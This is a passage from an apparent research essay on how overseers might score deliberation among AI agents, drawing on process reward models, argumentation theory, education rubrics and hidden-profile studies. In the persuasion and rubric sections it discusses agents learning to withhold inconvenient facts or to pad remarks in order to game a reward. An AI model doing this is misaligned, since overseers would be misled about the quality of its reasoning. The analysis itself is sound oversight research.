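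On a test of finding the first error in a solution, their 7-billion-parameter scorer got 40.2 out of 100. A scorer built on the same model but trained on rollout labels got 27.8, and the best rival method got 38.1. All three scores are low, and scorers trained on human step labels still do better.

In another experiment, which may matter more to an overseer, they reduced the human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues to one verdict per solution on whether it contained any error. A scorer trained on these verdicts performed nearly as well as one trained on every step label. Outcome labels therefore seem to fall short partly because they count bad reasoning as good when it reaches the right answer. An overseer who can tell that a piece of reasoning went wrong, but not where, may still be able to train a scorer that finds the error.

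Gan and colleagues object to the weakest-link principle itself, because current models often notice and fix their own mistakes. Their scorer estimates two probabilities for each step. One is that the step breaks reasoning that was valid, and the other is that it repairs reasoning that was not. Suppose the reasoning is valid at the start and a step has a 0.9 chance of breaking it, which leaves a 0.1 chance that it is still valid. If the next step has a 0.8 chance of repairing an error and a 0.05 chance of introducing one, the chance that the reasoning is valid becomes

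0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.815

Under the weakest-link principle, the score could never rise above 0.1 again. Gan and colleagues trained their scorer on a fifth of the human step labels, together with many outcome labels. The scorer beat an established process reward model by 5.6% on average when guiding a search through partial solutions, and by 2.1% as a training reward.

### Questions, objections and withdrawn claims

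The idea of repair is useful for groups, where members often correct each other. But these methods were all designed for a single model that writes statements, and much of what people do in a deliberation is neither true nor false. Suppose T1 begins with an agent asking whether anyone knows something about A that the others haven't heard. The question brings out the six missing facts, but an annotator can't label it true or false. Under the instructions of Lightman and colleagues, the annotator could label it positive because it is reasonable and moves the discussion forward. The annotator would then be judging how useful the question is, which is much harder to agree on than arithmetic.

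Labelling an objection by whether the claim it challenges was true creates a similar problem. An engineer who asks for evidence that a pump is reliable has done something worthwhile even if the pump turns out to be reliable, but this labelling would punish the engineer for checking.

When a member withdraws a claim, the label for the withdrawal depends on whether the claim was wrong. Uesato and colleagues' rule treats everything after a major mistake as incorrect, including the remark that takes it back. Gan and colleagues' scorer could count that remark as a repair. But a member may instead drop a true claim because two others disagree with it, and "I take that back" looks the same in the transcript either way.

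Plain disagreement is an even bigger problem for the rule that the reasoning so far must contain no error. If one engineer says a pump needs servicing every year and another says every two years, at least one of them is wrong, so the transcript fails from that point on, however well they settle the question. Each step of T2 would pass, so multiplying the scores would give a result close to 1. This kind of scorer would rate T2 above a version of T1 in which the agents briefly argued about one of the facts.

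With rollouts, an overseer can at least score any remark, including a question. With AI agents, the overseer could restart T1 eight times from just after the question and count how often the group chooses A. Nobody can do this with a meeting of people, and the overseer must already know that A is better. This method would also give high scores to the wrong remarks. If the overseer restarts T3 just after an agent announces its hunch and the group follows it to A every time, the hunch scores 1.0.

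## Judging arguments

Marking each step true or false works for mathematics, but people who deliberate mostly give each other reasons that fall short of proof. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin complained in 1958 that logicians treated proofs as the model for all reasoning. He wrote that a solution to a mathematical problem may be "seducingly elegant" as a specimen but "could hardly be less representative". He and later argumentation theorists developed standards for ordinary arguments, in which a speaker supports a claim with premises. An overseer can apply most of these standards without knowing whether the claim is true.

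### The parts of an argument

Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains the model's six parts of an argument with Toulmin's best-known example. The *claim* is that a man called Harry is a British subject, and the *data* supporting it are that he was born in Bermuda. The *warrant* connects the data to the claim with a general rule: people born in Bermuda will usually be British. The *backing* is the reason to trust that rule, here the nationality laws. Because the rule has exceptions, the claim needs a *qualifier* such as "presumably". A *rebuttal* is a circumstance that would defeat the claim, for example that Harry has since become an American.

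Suppose that options A and B in T2 are pumps. One agent argues from the four facts everybody knows, saying, "B is cheaper, quieter, lighter and easier to install, so we should buy it." The agent states its data and claim but not its warrant, which must be something like "the pump with more advantages is usually the better buy". It gives no qualifier or rebuttal. The obvious rebuttal is that A has even more advantages, so an overseer who asked the agent what would defeat its claim would in effect be asking for the missing facts.

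Toulmin's model helps an overseer see which parts of an argument are missing, but it helps less in judging whether the parts present are any good. Toulmin thought the standards for that differ between fields. "A whale will be a mammal" and "a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim" look like the same kind of warrant, but the first rests on a system of classification and the second on statistics. An overseer therefore has to know something about a field to judge arguments in it.

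### Testing the premises

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, survey theories of argument quality. For logical quality, they use a three-part test from the philosophers Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair:

- *Acceptable*: it is rational for the audience to believe each premise. "B never breaks down" fails.
- *Relevant*: each premise counts for or against the conclusion. "B's maker sponsors our football club" fails.
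- *Sufficient*: the premises together give enough reason to draw the conclusion. "B is cheaper, so we should buy it" probably fails.

The test uses acceptability instead of truth, which is often unclear when people argue. This suits an overseer, who may not know the truth either. Sufficiency is harder to apply because the test doesn't specify how much support is enough.

The philosopher Douglas Walton made such judgements more concrete by sorting everyday arguments into types, called schemes, and attaching *critical questions* to each. The argument from expert opinion is one of the most familiar:

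> E is an expert in field F. E asserts that claim C, which belongs to F, is true. So C is presumably true.

It has six critical questions:

1. How credible is E as an expert?
2. Is E an expert in the field that C belongs to?
3. What exactly did E say that implies C?
4. Is E personally trustworthy?
5. Does C agree with what other experts say?
6. Does E have evidence for C?

Suppose an engineer argues that B will last ten years because the supplier's technician said so. The group should ask the fourth and sixth questions, because the technician's employer sells B. If nobody asks them, the overseer can mark the group down, even if B does last ten years.

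Critical questions also let the overseer credit questions and objections, which a scorer that marks each step true or false cannot label. But anyone who knows the list can ask all six questions about every claim, and the group would never finish, so the overseer still has to judge which questions were worth asking.

### Rules for an exchange

The Dutch theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst turned from single arguments to how people should behave when they try to settle a disagreement. ICAR's *Rules*, an entry in a French research laboratory's online dictionary of argumentation, lists their ten rules. In plainer words:

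1. Nobody may stop others from stating a view or questioning one.
2. Anyone who states a view must defend it when asked.
3. Critics must attack the view that the other side actually holds.
4. Speakers must defend a view with relevant arguments.
5. Nobody may invent unstated premises for the other side, or disown their own.
6. Nobody may pretend that the parties have agreed on a starting point, or deny that they have.
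7. Reasoning that a speaker presents as logically conclusive must be valid.
8. Other reasoning must use a suitable scheme and apply it correctly.
9. A speaker whose defence fails must give up the view, and critics must drop their doubts if it succeeds.
10. Everyone must speak clearly and not twist what others say.

On this theory, a fallacy is any breach of these rules. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2009), in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness*, give an example from a Dutch newspaper. A man hinted that some money had a suspicious source, then said he couldn't prove it and that it was not his responsibility to find out. He broke the second rule, because the burden of proof was his.

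An overseer can check the second rule by finding each challenge in the transcript and looking for the reply. The ninth rule helps the overseer judge withdrawals. If a member takes back a claim after failing to answer an objection, the withdrawal is a good move. If the member had answered every objection and two others simply kept disagreeing, those two broke the rule. However, few defences of a pump are conclusive, so the overseer must often decide whether one was good enough. An overseer who applied the rule too strictly would also penalise the lasting dissent that Estlund's and Peter's theories allow.

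The T2 group breaks none of the ten rules and would also pass a mechanical check of Longino's norms. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst wrote the rules for people who already disagree, and the T2 agents never disagreed. Their politeness may partly explain why, since ICAR notes that concern for relationships can keep people from voicing disagreement.

### Three kinds of quality

Wachsmuth and colleagues combined these traditions into a taxonomy with three main dimensions. *Cogency* is logical quality, and its parts are Johnson and Blair's three conditions. *Effectiveness* is rhetorical quality, or how well the argument persuades the audience. *Reasonableness* is dialectical quality, or how much the argument helps resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept. Eleven sub-dimensions and a rating for overall quality bring the total to fifteen dimensions.

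They had three experts rate 320 short texts from online debate sites as low, medium or high on each dimension. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) later calculated the agreement among all three experts in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* The last column of the table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The third column shows how a rater who sees only the transcript might score the argument for B in T2.

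| Dimension | What the rater judges | T2 argument | Expert agreement (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** | Whether the premises support the conclusion | High | 0.38 |
| Local acceptability | Whether the premises are worth believing | High | 0.33 |
| Local relevance | Whether they bear on the conclusion | High | 0.41 |
| Local sufficiency | Whether they are enough to justify it | High | 0.27 |
| **Effectiveness** | Whether the argument persuades the audience | High | 0.33 |
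| Credibility | Whether it makes the speaker worth believing | High | 0.23 |
| Emotional appeal | Whether it stirs feelings that open the audience to it | Medium | 0.21 |
| Clarity | Whether the language is clear and to the point | High | 0.25 |
| Appropriateness | Whether the style suits the issue | High | 0.17 |
| Arrangement | Whether the parts come in the right order | High | 0.26 |
| **Reasonableness** | Whether it helps settle the issue acceptably | High | 0.45 |
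| Global acceptability | Whether the audience accepts the arguments and their wording | High | 0.39 |
| Global relevance | Whether it helps the group reach a conclusion | High | 0.26 |
| Global sufficiency | Whether it answers foreseeable objections | Low | 0.17 |

The argument does well on everything except global sufficiency. The speaker doesn't mention any advantages of the other pump, though anyone choosing between two pumps can foresee that it has some. But global sufficiency is also one of the two dimensions on which the experts agreed least. A low score on it may not distinguish T2 either, because few people who argue online answer objections. Of the 304 texts that all the experts considered arguments, 231 received a low score for global sufficiency and only one received a high score.

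Wachsmuth and colleagues reported somewhat higher agreement, from 0.26 to 0.51, but only for the two experts who agreed most on each dimension. They also point out that at least two of the three experts gave the same score in 87.5% to 98% of cases, but this would happen 78% of the time if three people chose at random among three scores.

Raters can agree more closely on narrower material. *What Pulls the Strings?* (2025), a study of how people discuss the usability of open-source software, applied the same taxonomy to 25 discussions. Two of its researchers reached an average of 0.77 on Cohen's κ, a similar measure of agreement. They had already analysed the arguments in those discussions together, which probably helped. An overseer who judges one kind of decision with well-practised raters might hope for agreement closer to this figure than to those in the table.

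### Whether persuasion should count

Effectiveness is a dangerous criterion for an overseer whose scores have consequences. The agent who argued for B persuaded both of the others, so it gets full marks for effectiveness, although B is the worse pump. If the overseer keeps rewarding effectiveness, agents will learn to use whatever persuades, and persuasion depends on more than the merits of a claim. Wachsmuth and colleagues cite a study of an online forum in which authors' reputations affected how persuasive their arguments were.

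In a hidden profile, rewarding persuasion would do direct harm. The agent arguing for B also knows two advantages of A, and mentioning them would make its case less persuasive, so the reward encourages it to withhold the facts the group most needs.

Dropping the word "effectiveness" from the rubric may not be enough, because raters seem to reward persuasion anyway. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) discusses a project in which people judged whether they would recommend an argument to a friend for use in a speech. They barely agreed with one another (κ = 0.12). On a sample of 100 arguments, their answers matched effectiveness more closely than any other dimension in the taxonomy. Wachsmuth and colleagues' experts also gave similar scores for effectiveness and cogency, with a correlation of 0.81. This could mean that good logic is persuasive,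 or that raters who find an argument persuasive tend to think its logic is good.

An argument that nobody understands cannot help a group. If an agent in T1 had reported its two facts about A in jargon that the others couldn't follow, the facts would have been useless to them. This is a reason to reward clarity and good order, but not agreement. An overseer could check whether another member can restate the argument correctly, and give credit for that even if the member still rejects it. The experts' scores for clarity and effectiveness had a correlation of only 0.35, so it seems possible to reward clarity without rewarding much effectiveness.

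Another solution is for the overseer to imagine a better audience. The philosopher Chaïm Perelman distinguished persuading a particular audience from convincing all reasonable beings. Wachsmuth and colleagues left the second out of their taxonomy, partly because theorists doubt that anyone can do it. This standard would also be hard to apply to T2, since a reasonable audience that knew only the four facts for B would choose B too. The overseer would have to imagine an audience that knew all ten facts.

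### How well language models rate arguments

In 2024, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues tested whether AI systems could do this rating by giving the expert-rated texts to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. The models were much more consistent than people. Three runs of PaLM 2 agreed almost perfectly with each other (α of 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the instructions), compared with 0.40 for the experts and 0.37 for students.

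But a model's ratings can be consistent and still be wrong. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compared the models with the experts only on texts where all three experts had given the same score, which are presumably the easier ones. PaLM 2's agreement with the experts reached 0.71 on its best dimensions. GPT-3.5's ratings systematically disagreed with theirs on whether premises were sufficient and whether the author had answered objections. Adding five PaLM 2 ratings to the three experts' ratings raised the agreement of the whole set from 0.40 to 0.50, but some of that rise may just reflect agreement among PaLM 2's own ratings, which made up five of the eight.

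Dhole, Shu and Agichtein (2024), in *ConQRet*, got better results from a newer model, GPT-4o, by asking it to score all the dimensions at once. The scores changed with the order in which the prompt listed the dimensions, so they averaged over three orders. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts on overall quality was 0.48, slightly above the crowd workers' 0.43. Its agreement on global sufficiency, the dimension on which the T2 argument fails, was 0.53, while the crowd workers did worse than chance.

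They also replaced sentences in well-sourced arguments with statements that contradicted the sources. The judges gave lower scores to arguments with many replaced sentences, but their scores did not reliably reflect smaller differences in the number replaced. A judge may therefore miss a single false premise, which is enough to mislead a group.

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, May 2026) reports a larger comparison of 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models compared 13,952 pairs drawn from 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics, rather than scoring arguments one at a time. For each pair, they chose the better argument or declared a tie, separately for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. Each model judged every pair three times, and the majority answer counted. Ocampo and colleagues then compared these answers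 with those of crowd workers.

To turn the choices into a ranking, they used the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assigns each argument a strength γ so that

P(argument i beats argument j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

If one argument has strength 3 and another has strength 1, the first should win 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of their comparisons. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that best explain all the observed choices, counting a tie as one win for each side. An overseer can use these strengths to rank arguments, but not to judge whether any of them is good enough.

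The best model was Llama-70B with three worked examples in its instructions. It matched the crowd worker's answer on 52.9% of pairs. Choosing at random would match 35.8%, and always giving the most common answer would match about 47%. The model's ranking of the arguments correlated at 0.48 with the human ranking, compared with 0.12 for always giving the most common answer.

Ocampo and colleagues are too generous in describing the model's κ of 0.493 as moderate agreement. They calculate that random guessing scores 0.286, but it should score near zero on a measure that corrects for chance. The percentages are a safer guide, and they show the model scoring about six points higher than it would by giving the same answer every time.

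Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the crowd workers. Only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. It is also unclear whether the model distinguished the three kinds of quality, because it matched people equally often on all of them and was never instructed to ignore the other two when judging one. Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge that a model might mistake confident phrasing for good logic. They also note that newer models than those they tested were already available, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better.

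### Sound arguments and missing facts

Even a perfect rater of arguments could approve a group that reaches the wrong decision. Suppose the agent in T2 fixes the one fault in its argument by adding the two advantages of A it knows about, greater durability and lower power use, and explaining that B's four advantages outweigh them. The premises are now true and relevant, and they justify the conclusion as far as the agent can tell. The agent has also answered every objection it could foresee, so the argument deserves a high score for both cogency and reasonableness.

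If the other two agents then say "agreed", the group buys B. Each of them knew two more advantages of A, and sharing them would have given A six advantages to B's four, but neither agent made an argument that the overseer could mark down.

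## How education grades reasoning and group work

Examiners and teachers have judged reasoning apart from its result for much longer than machine learning researchers have. Mathematics examiners routinely give credit for sound work that ends in a wrong answer. Group work is harder to grade because, as in T2, a conversation can go wrong even when every remark in it looks reasonable.

### Marks for method

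Cambridge International, a British examining body, uses three main kinds of mark in A-level mathematics. Examiners give a *method mark* when a candidate applies a valid method to the problem, even if the candidate makes a numerical slip. They give an *accuracy mark* for a correct answer or intermediate result. They give the third kind for correct statements that do not depend on a method. Where the mark scheme allows *follow-through*, they also give the accuracy mark for work that proceeds correctly from an earlier wrong result.

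Suppose a pump delivers 12 litres a minute into an empty 200-litre tank. A candidate has to work out how much water the tank holds after 7 minutes, and then how much more would fit. The right answers are 84 and 116 litres, but the candidate multiplies wrongly.

| Candidate's line | Method mark | Accuracy mark | Label if everything from the first error on is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 12 = 94 | 1 | 0 | Incorrect |
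| 200 − 94 = 106 | 1 | 1 (follow-through) | Incorrect |

The candidate gets three marks out of four. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, neither line would earn any marks, and the candidate couldn't tell from the labels that the subtraction was fine. Jia, Fang and colleagues doubted that a step after an error can be correct by itself, but examiners can judge such a step by asking whether it would have been right if the earlier result had been right.

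An accuracy mark also depends on the method mark that goes with it. A candidate who reaches 116 by an invalid method does not earn the accuracy mark, so examiners already penalise T3 cases. They are more lenient when a candidate gives the right answer without working, because they may infer a valid method from the answer.

Follow-through would help an overseer treat a group fairly when one member misreads a figure and the others reason well from it. But it would also give the T2 agents full credit for choosing correctly from the four facts they discussed, so the overseer would need to mark fact-gathering separately. Examiners can also list the acceptable methods in advance because they know the question and its answer, but few groups work on questions whose answers are already known.

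### Thirteen verdicts on one conversation

Education researchers have proposed many ways to grade arguments between students. Clark, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *Analytic Frameworks for Assessing Dialogic Argumentation in Online Learning Environments*, tried 13 of them on the same short exchange. Two students, Fran and Amy, discuss whether objects in the same room stay at different temperatures. Fran thinks they do, because some materials conduct heat better than others. Amy replies, correctly, that all the objects reach room temperature and that conductivity only affects how quickly. Fran answers that a piece of metal was hotter than a piece of plastic after 30 seconds in hot water, and Amy gives in.

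Amy should not have given in, because the metal had warmed up faster, as her account predicts. Yet 11 of the 13 methods rate the exchange as good, and the other two rate it as fair. Clark and colleagues sort the methods into five families.

| What the family examines | An example | Its finding on Fran and Amy |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the arguments | Five levels, with the top two for clear rebuttals | Level 4, because Fran rebuts Amy |
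| Correctness of the content | Scores for the science and the evidence in each remark | Fair, because only one remark has sound science |
| Function of each remark | A program that takes words such as "because" as signs of a reason | Good, because the arguments form a long sequence |
| Kind of reasoning | A simplified list of Walton's schemes | Good, because both students reason from causes or evidence |
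| Pattern of the exchange | A cycle of argument, counterargument and reply | Good, because the cycle is complete |

The exchange is very short, and Clark and colleagues warn that many of the methods were meant for longer ones. But a longer transcript would not remove the main problem. Both "fair" ratings come from the family of methods that examines content, and a rater has to know the physics to notice that Fran is wrong. An overseer who knows the right answer is partly supervising the outcome again. Even without knowing it, an overseer could still ask whether Fran had answered Amy's point about speed, and would find that she had not.

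Armin Weinberger and Frank Fischer's method, from 2006, belongs to the fifth family but scores four dimensions separately:

- *Participation* is how much each member contributes and how evenly. Fran writes 81 words and Amy 34.
- The *epistemic* dimension covers whether members stay on the task and apply the right concepts to it properly. Amy does until her last remark, and Fran never does.
- The *argumentative* dimension covers whether claims have grounds and whether counterarguments and replies follow. Both students do well.
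- The *social mode* is how members use each other's contributions, for example by agreeing, by building them into their own case or by challenging them. Fran and Amy mostly challenge each other.

Separate scores let an overseer see that an exchange was well argued but mistaken. They would also identify T2, whose agents contribute evenly and stay on task but agree without raising counterarguments. Clark and colleagues' coding of Amy's concession is less convincing. They class it as integrating Fran's view with her own, but Amy abandons a correct view that nobody has refuted.

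### Agreeing too quickly and arguing to win

Asterhan (2013), in *Epistemic and interpersonal dimensions of peer argumentation*, suggests that some students agree quickly and others try to win because they want to avoid the social risks of disagreement. A student who disagrees with a partner risks harming the relationship, and a student whose partner disagrees may feel incompetent.

The examples come from undergraduates who watched a film about evolution and then discussed questions in pairs. One student, Ella, explained that ducks have webbed feet because those with feet suited to water survived. Her partner Alicia restated this as ducks developing webbed feet in order to survive, a different and mistaken explanation. Ella said yes, and they moved on. Two other students, Oren and Eyal, argued at length, with some sarcasm, and came close to the right explanation. Neither did any better on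 the later test.

Asterhan recommends a kind of talk between these two, in which students challenge ideas and also build on them. Coders tell the three kinds apart by classifying what each turn does and separately noting whether it sounds competitive or collaborative. Challenges, counterarguments and rebuttals are critical moves, while explanations, supporting reasons and agreements are building moves. Consensus-seeking talk has few critical moves. Adversarial talk has many critical moves, few building moves and a competitive tone. The recommended kind has many moves of both types and a collaborative tone.

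Two coders agreed well on both classifications (κ of 0.80 and 0.79), although they compared their codes for only about three of the 19 conversations. In a related experiment, pairs told that the goal was to win made more critical moves and sounded more competitive than pairs told that the goal was to learn. The pairs whose talk was both critical and constructive learned the most. This supports the recommendation, but the experiment measured what each student learned, not the quality of a joint decision.

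T2 is consensus-seeking talk, so an overseer could mark it down for lacking critical moves even without a record of what the agents knew. But T1 might get the same low mark, because three agents who list all ten facts and see that six favour A may have nothing left to dispute.

### PISA's standardised partner

Even if raters agree on what good talk looks like, a student's performance in a group still depends on the other members. A good listener can't show much skill with a partner who won't speak. In 2015 the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a survey of 15-year-olds, dealt with this by giving students computer agents as partners. Sun, Shute and colleagues explain in *The relationship between collaborative problem solving behaviors and solution outcomes* that students chose their replies from a fixed list and got credit for the quality of their choices.

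The test crosses three collaborative skills with four problem-solving skills, giving twelve combined skills. The collaborative skills are reaching a shared understanding, acting together and keeping the team organised. The problem-solving skills are exploring the problem, representing it, planning and carrying out a solution, and monitoring progress. The T2 agents lack one of the twelve combined skills, finding out what the other members know and can do.

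Critics object that choosing ready-made replies to scripted partners doesn't resemble real conversation. A student might recognise "What information do you have?" as the best reply on a list but never think to ask it in a meeting. Sun, Shute and colleagues still consider the design a practical way to test large numbers of students consistently.

Testing with scripted partners may suit AI agents better than students, because an agent can answer the partners in its own words. An overseer could place one agent with two partners who each hold two facts about A and reveal them only if asked. The overseer would then know exactly what everyone knew and could repeat the test as often as necessary. However, the test would measure the agent's skill, not the quality of deliberation among real members.

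### Nine dimensions of collaboration

In *A rating scheme for assessing the quality of computer-supported collaboration processes*, Meier, Spada and Rummel (2007) graded whole conversations between real partners. In each pair, a medical student and a psychology student talked by video for about 55 minutes and wrote a joint diagnosis of an invented patient. The case required both kinds of expertise, so each partner needed the other's knowledge, much as in a hidden profile.

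Meier and colleagues first tried to derive criteria from the data alone. A close reading of four conversations produced six categories, but these fitted the original four so closely that two coders found it hard to agree when they applied them to other pairs. They then added ideas from research on group work and arrived at nine dimensions. A handbook describes ideal behaviour on each, and raters judge how well a pair matches it, from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good).

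One rater scored all 40 pairs, and a trained second rater scored eight of them. The last column of the table gives their agreement as an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores are unrelated.

| Dimension | Ideal behaviour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sustaining mutual understanding | Partners speak clearly and check that the other has understood | 0.67 |
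| Dialogue management | They take turns smoothly | 0.52 |
| Information pooling | They gather as many relevant facts as possible and draw on each other's expertise | 0.42 |
| Reaching consensus | They weigh arguments for and against, even if they agree from the start | 0.66 |
| Task division | They split the work sensibly into joint and individual parts | 0.83 |
| Time management | They watch the time and leave enough for what remains | 0.86 |
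| Technical coordination | They use the software well and agree who writes when | 0.82 |
| Reciprocal interaction | They treat each other with respect and contribute as equals | 0.48 |
| Individual task orientation | Each works actively towards a good solution | 0.19 (psychology student), 0.38 (medical student) |

Meier and colleagues wanted agreement above 0.7, the level at which ratings allow meaningful comparisons between groups of pairs. Only the three coordination dimensions reached it. The figures are imprecise because they come from only eight pairs. The 0.42 for information pooling, for example, has an approximate 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.8.

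T2 would clearly score poorly on information pooling, because the agents didn't pool what they knew, and on reaching consensus, because they agreed on B without looking for anything against it. The raters' agreement was close to 0.7 on reaching consensus but much lower on information pooling, which matters most in a hidden profile. This is probably because anyone watching can see whether a pair is running out of time, but to judge pooling a rater must know which facts were relevant and who had them.

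### Rating quality or counting behaviour

Asterhan's coders classify turns so that researchers can count them. Meier and colleagues decided against counting because the same behaviour can be a good or a bad sign. Suppose one pair makes two remarks about dividing the work and another makes thirty. A count would favour the second pair, but that pair has less time left for the diagnosis and may have needed thirty remarks because most of them settled nothing. A rater can take this into account by comparing the whole conversation with the ideal.

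Rating was also quicker because nobody had to transcribe the recordings. An hour of video took about two hours to watch and score. But the ratings were less detailed. A pair that scores −1 for reaching consensus can't tell from the score which objection it ignored. Ratings also depend on the rater's interpretation, so Meier and colleagues needed a handbook and training sessions.

A rubric for group work can easily go back to counting how often students do something. *Multimodal learning analytics of collaborative patterns during pair programming in higher education* uses a rubric built on the same dimensions. For mutual understanding, students get the lowest score if they "never or rarely" sought feedback from each other, and the highest if they did so "frequently" and came to understand each other. An agent trained on that rubric could raise its score by asking "Does that make sense?" after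 every remark.

Kahrimanis, Chounta and Avouris also preferred trained raters in *Validating Empirically a Rating Approach for Quantifying the Quality of Collaboration* (2012), because important aspects of collaboration are hard to put into formal rules. Their raters scored 228 pairs. Agreement between raters is not always low. In *Assessing Collaboration Quality in Synchronous CSCL Problem-Solving Activities* (2009), Kahrimanis, Meier and colleagues reduced the rubric to seven dimensions for students drawing diagrams of algorithms, and found high agreement on all seven across 101 sessions.

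That result doesn't show that raters can agree on whether members shared what only they knew, as solving a hidden profile requires. *Rating the quality of collaboration during networked problem solving activities*, by Voyiatzaki, Meier and colleagues, reports that both partners were first-year computing students with the same background, so they had few separate facts to pool. The researchers therefore replaced the rubric's information pooling dimension with one about exchanging knowledge and explaining one's actions. Raters can evidently agree on whether students explain themselves.

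### Good collaboration and good diagnoses

An expert also graded each of the 40 diagnoses, much as a schoolteacher would. Meier and colleagues found no substantial correlation between these grades and any of the nine dimensions, and called the result disappointing. They point out that a correlation depends on how reliably both the grades and the dimensions are measured. The cases were complex, which made the diagnoses hard to grade. They expected a stronger relation on problems whose solutions are easier to evaluate.

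Some arithmetic shows how far this explanation can go. Random errors in measurement shrink a correlation according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of process score × reliability of outcome score)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.5. The reliability of the diagnosis grades is unknown because only one expert assigned them, but suppose it was also 0.5. The expected correlation is then 0.5 × √(0.42 × 0.5) = 0.23 for information pooling and 0.5 × √(0.86 × 0.5) = 0.33 for time management. With 40 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant. The study would probably have missed a fairly strong effect of pooling, and could easily have missed one of time management. Its null result is therefore weak evidence that good collaboration doesn't matter.

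Ratings on the three coordination dimensions correlated at 0.41 to 0.59 with a test in which students described an ideal collaboration. However, most of the pairs had just been trained in collaboration, which could have improved both their behaviour and their test answers. Pairs who had watched a model collaboration with added explanations scored about two points higher on time management than untrained pairs, on a five-point scale. Rummel, Spada and Hauser (2009), in *Learning to collaborate while being scripted or by observing a model*, report that this training gave the best results on both process and outcome measures, but the differences in the quality of the diagnoses were small enough to be due to chance.

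A robotics competition tests the explanation better, because referees can score a robot's performance far more easily than an expert can grade a diagnosis. Menekse, Higashi and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Robotics Teams' Collaboration Quality on Team Performance*, studied 61 teams of schoolchildren. Each team spent about ten minutes planning a program to steer a robot around obstacles while two judges rated its collaboration from 1 to 3. Teams received the top score if members built on each other's statements, asked each other why and how, and reached conclusions together. The judges could not see the teams' robot scores, and their ratings had an average reliability of 0.84.

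The collaboration ratings correlated at 0.39 with the robots' performance in the competition, so collaboration alone accounts for about 15% of the variance in performance (0.39²). Robot design mediated almost all of this relationship, as one would expect if working well together helps a team build a better robot. In their abstract, Menekse and colleagues give an R² of 0.50 for collaboration quality, but that figure is for four measures combined, including robot design.

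This fits Meier and colleagues' explanation but can't confirm it, because the rubric, the task and the students' ages also differed. More experienced teams also collaborated better, and their experience could have improved their robots in other ways. The judges also rated a separate ten-minute exercise, not the months of work behind each robot. The correlation suggests that teams with good habits build better robots, but an overseer scoring one transcript needs to know whether the quality of that discussion predicts the quality of the resulting decision.

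## Whether the group used what its members knew

Meier and colleagues' raters had to judge how well groups pooled information without a list of what each member knew. Psychologists who study hidden profiles have such a list because they hand out the facts themselves.

### Why groups leave facts out

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, though the four members together had all eight. The researchers warned all the students that others might know things they didn't.

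Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with split information. Discussion did not correct the mistake. In the version that made B look best, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it.

Stasser and Titus explain this with two biases. The first is mostly arithmetic, because a fact that more people know has more chances to come up. Suppose each of three members mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66, and a fact that only one knows comes up with probability 0.3. Second, people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. In a hidden profile, both biases favour the worse option.

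They also expected disagreement to help, so they split some groups between B and C. These groups chose A even less often than the groups that leaned towards B (12% against 24%, a difference that could be chance). All seven groups that chose A when information was divided among members had at least two members who already preferred it. An overseer who rewarded any disagreement would have rewarded groups for arguing about the two worse candidates.

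Their evidence about what the groups discussed is indirect, because it comes from what students could recall before and after the discussion. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, looked at the discussions themselves. Groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts all three members had than about unshared facts, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how many unshared facts they discussed. An overseer could therefore count the unshared facts that come up and give no credit for going over the shared ones.

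A later meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) covered 65 hidden-profile studies spanning 25 years. According to *Consilience* (2026), a paper on communication between AI agents, the meta-analysis found that groups spent far more of their discussion on facts everyone had than on facts only one member had. Groups with a hidden profile also found the right answer significantly less often than fully informed groups. *Consilience* adds that groups of language models fail in many of the same ways. Researchers test for these failures with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for AI agents.

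A group may mention the relevant facts and still not use them well. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, distinguish how a group discusses information from how it processes it, and say that either can be too shallow or too biased. People who already prefer one option tend to play down new facts about another. Experiments on this effect suggest that almost half of groups would still fail to choose the best option even if their members shared every relevant fact.

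### Tracking facts through a discussion

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, built a system called DelibTrace that follows each fact through a discussion between AI agents. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5 breaks a background text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each make sense alone, and then merges or drops some until at most 15 remain.
2. GPT-5 marks a fact as *critical* if it could influence the answer to a yes-or-no question about the text.
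3. It sorts the facts into four overlapping sets, none of them complete. Each agent gets one set and an assigned stance, yes or no.
4. Each agent writes an opening post that mentions all its facts. The agents then read each other's posts and rewrite their own, for three rounds.
5. After each round, GPT-5 lists the facts and the stance in each agent's latest post.

The retention score uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of facts that two sets have in common by the number that appear in either:

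J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

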